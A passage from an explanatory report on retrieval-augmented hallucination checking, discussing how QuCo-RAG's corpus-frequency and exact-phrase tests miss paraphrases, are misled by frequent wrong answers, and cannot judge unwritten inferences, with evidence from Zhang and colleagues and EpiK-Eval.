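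They then also required the corpus to contain the first name, the relation and the second name as one exact phrase. This raised the share of false sentences caught to 77% and 81%, and improved final accuracy by about two percentage points. But the sample contained only false sentences, so a check that flagged every sentence would have caught 100% of them. The number of retrievals rose by 39% to 51%, and some of the extra ones were probably for true claims that appear in the corpus in different words.

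Exact matching misses paraphrases. A question that uses "NYC" may get a count of zero for a fact that the corpus reports about "New York City". Zhang and colleagues found that 21% of the four-token sequences and 44% of the five-token sequences in NQ-Open questions never occur in their corpus, including ordinary phrases such as "asked king to send him". A false alarm makes QuCo-RAG run an unnecessary search, but a system that refused to answer whenever the count was zero would turn away many questions it could answer.

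High counts can mislead in these tests as well. Zhang and colleagues observed that very frequent answers were often wrong, because the model had fallen back on a common pattern. In some cases it answered only "Q:", the usual start of a question, which is extremely common in the corpus but has nothing to do with the question asked.

Training counts are least informative about correct inferences that nobody has written down. There are about 81 trillion ordered pairs of seven-digit numbers, so a corpus of 4 trillion tokens must be missing at least 95% of the additions. A model that has learned to add can still get the missing ones right. The birthday bound doesn't apply to addition, because sums follow a pattern.

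Models are less reliable at combining facts from several documents than at repeating them, though. In *EpiK-Eval* (2023), models learned short stories either whole or divided among separate documents. Both groups made almost no false statements about the stories they had trained on, but on new questions the models trained on divided stories made many more than those trained on whole ones. So a conclusion with a low count because no document states it can be right or wrong. QuCo-RAG skips sentences that only draw a conclusion, such as "Thus, Kumbasaram came out first". This prevents needless searches when the conclusion is right but leaves wrong ones unchecked.
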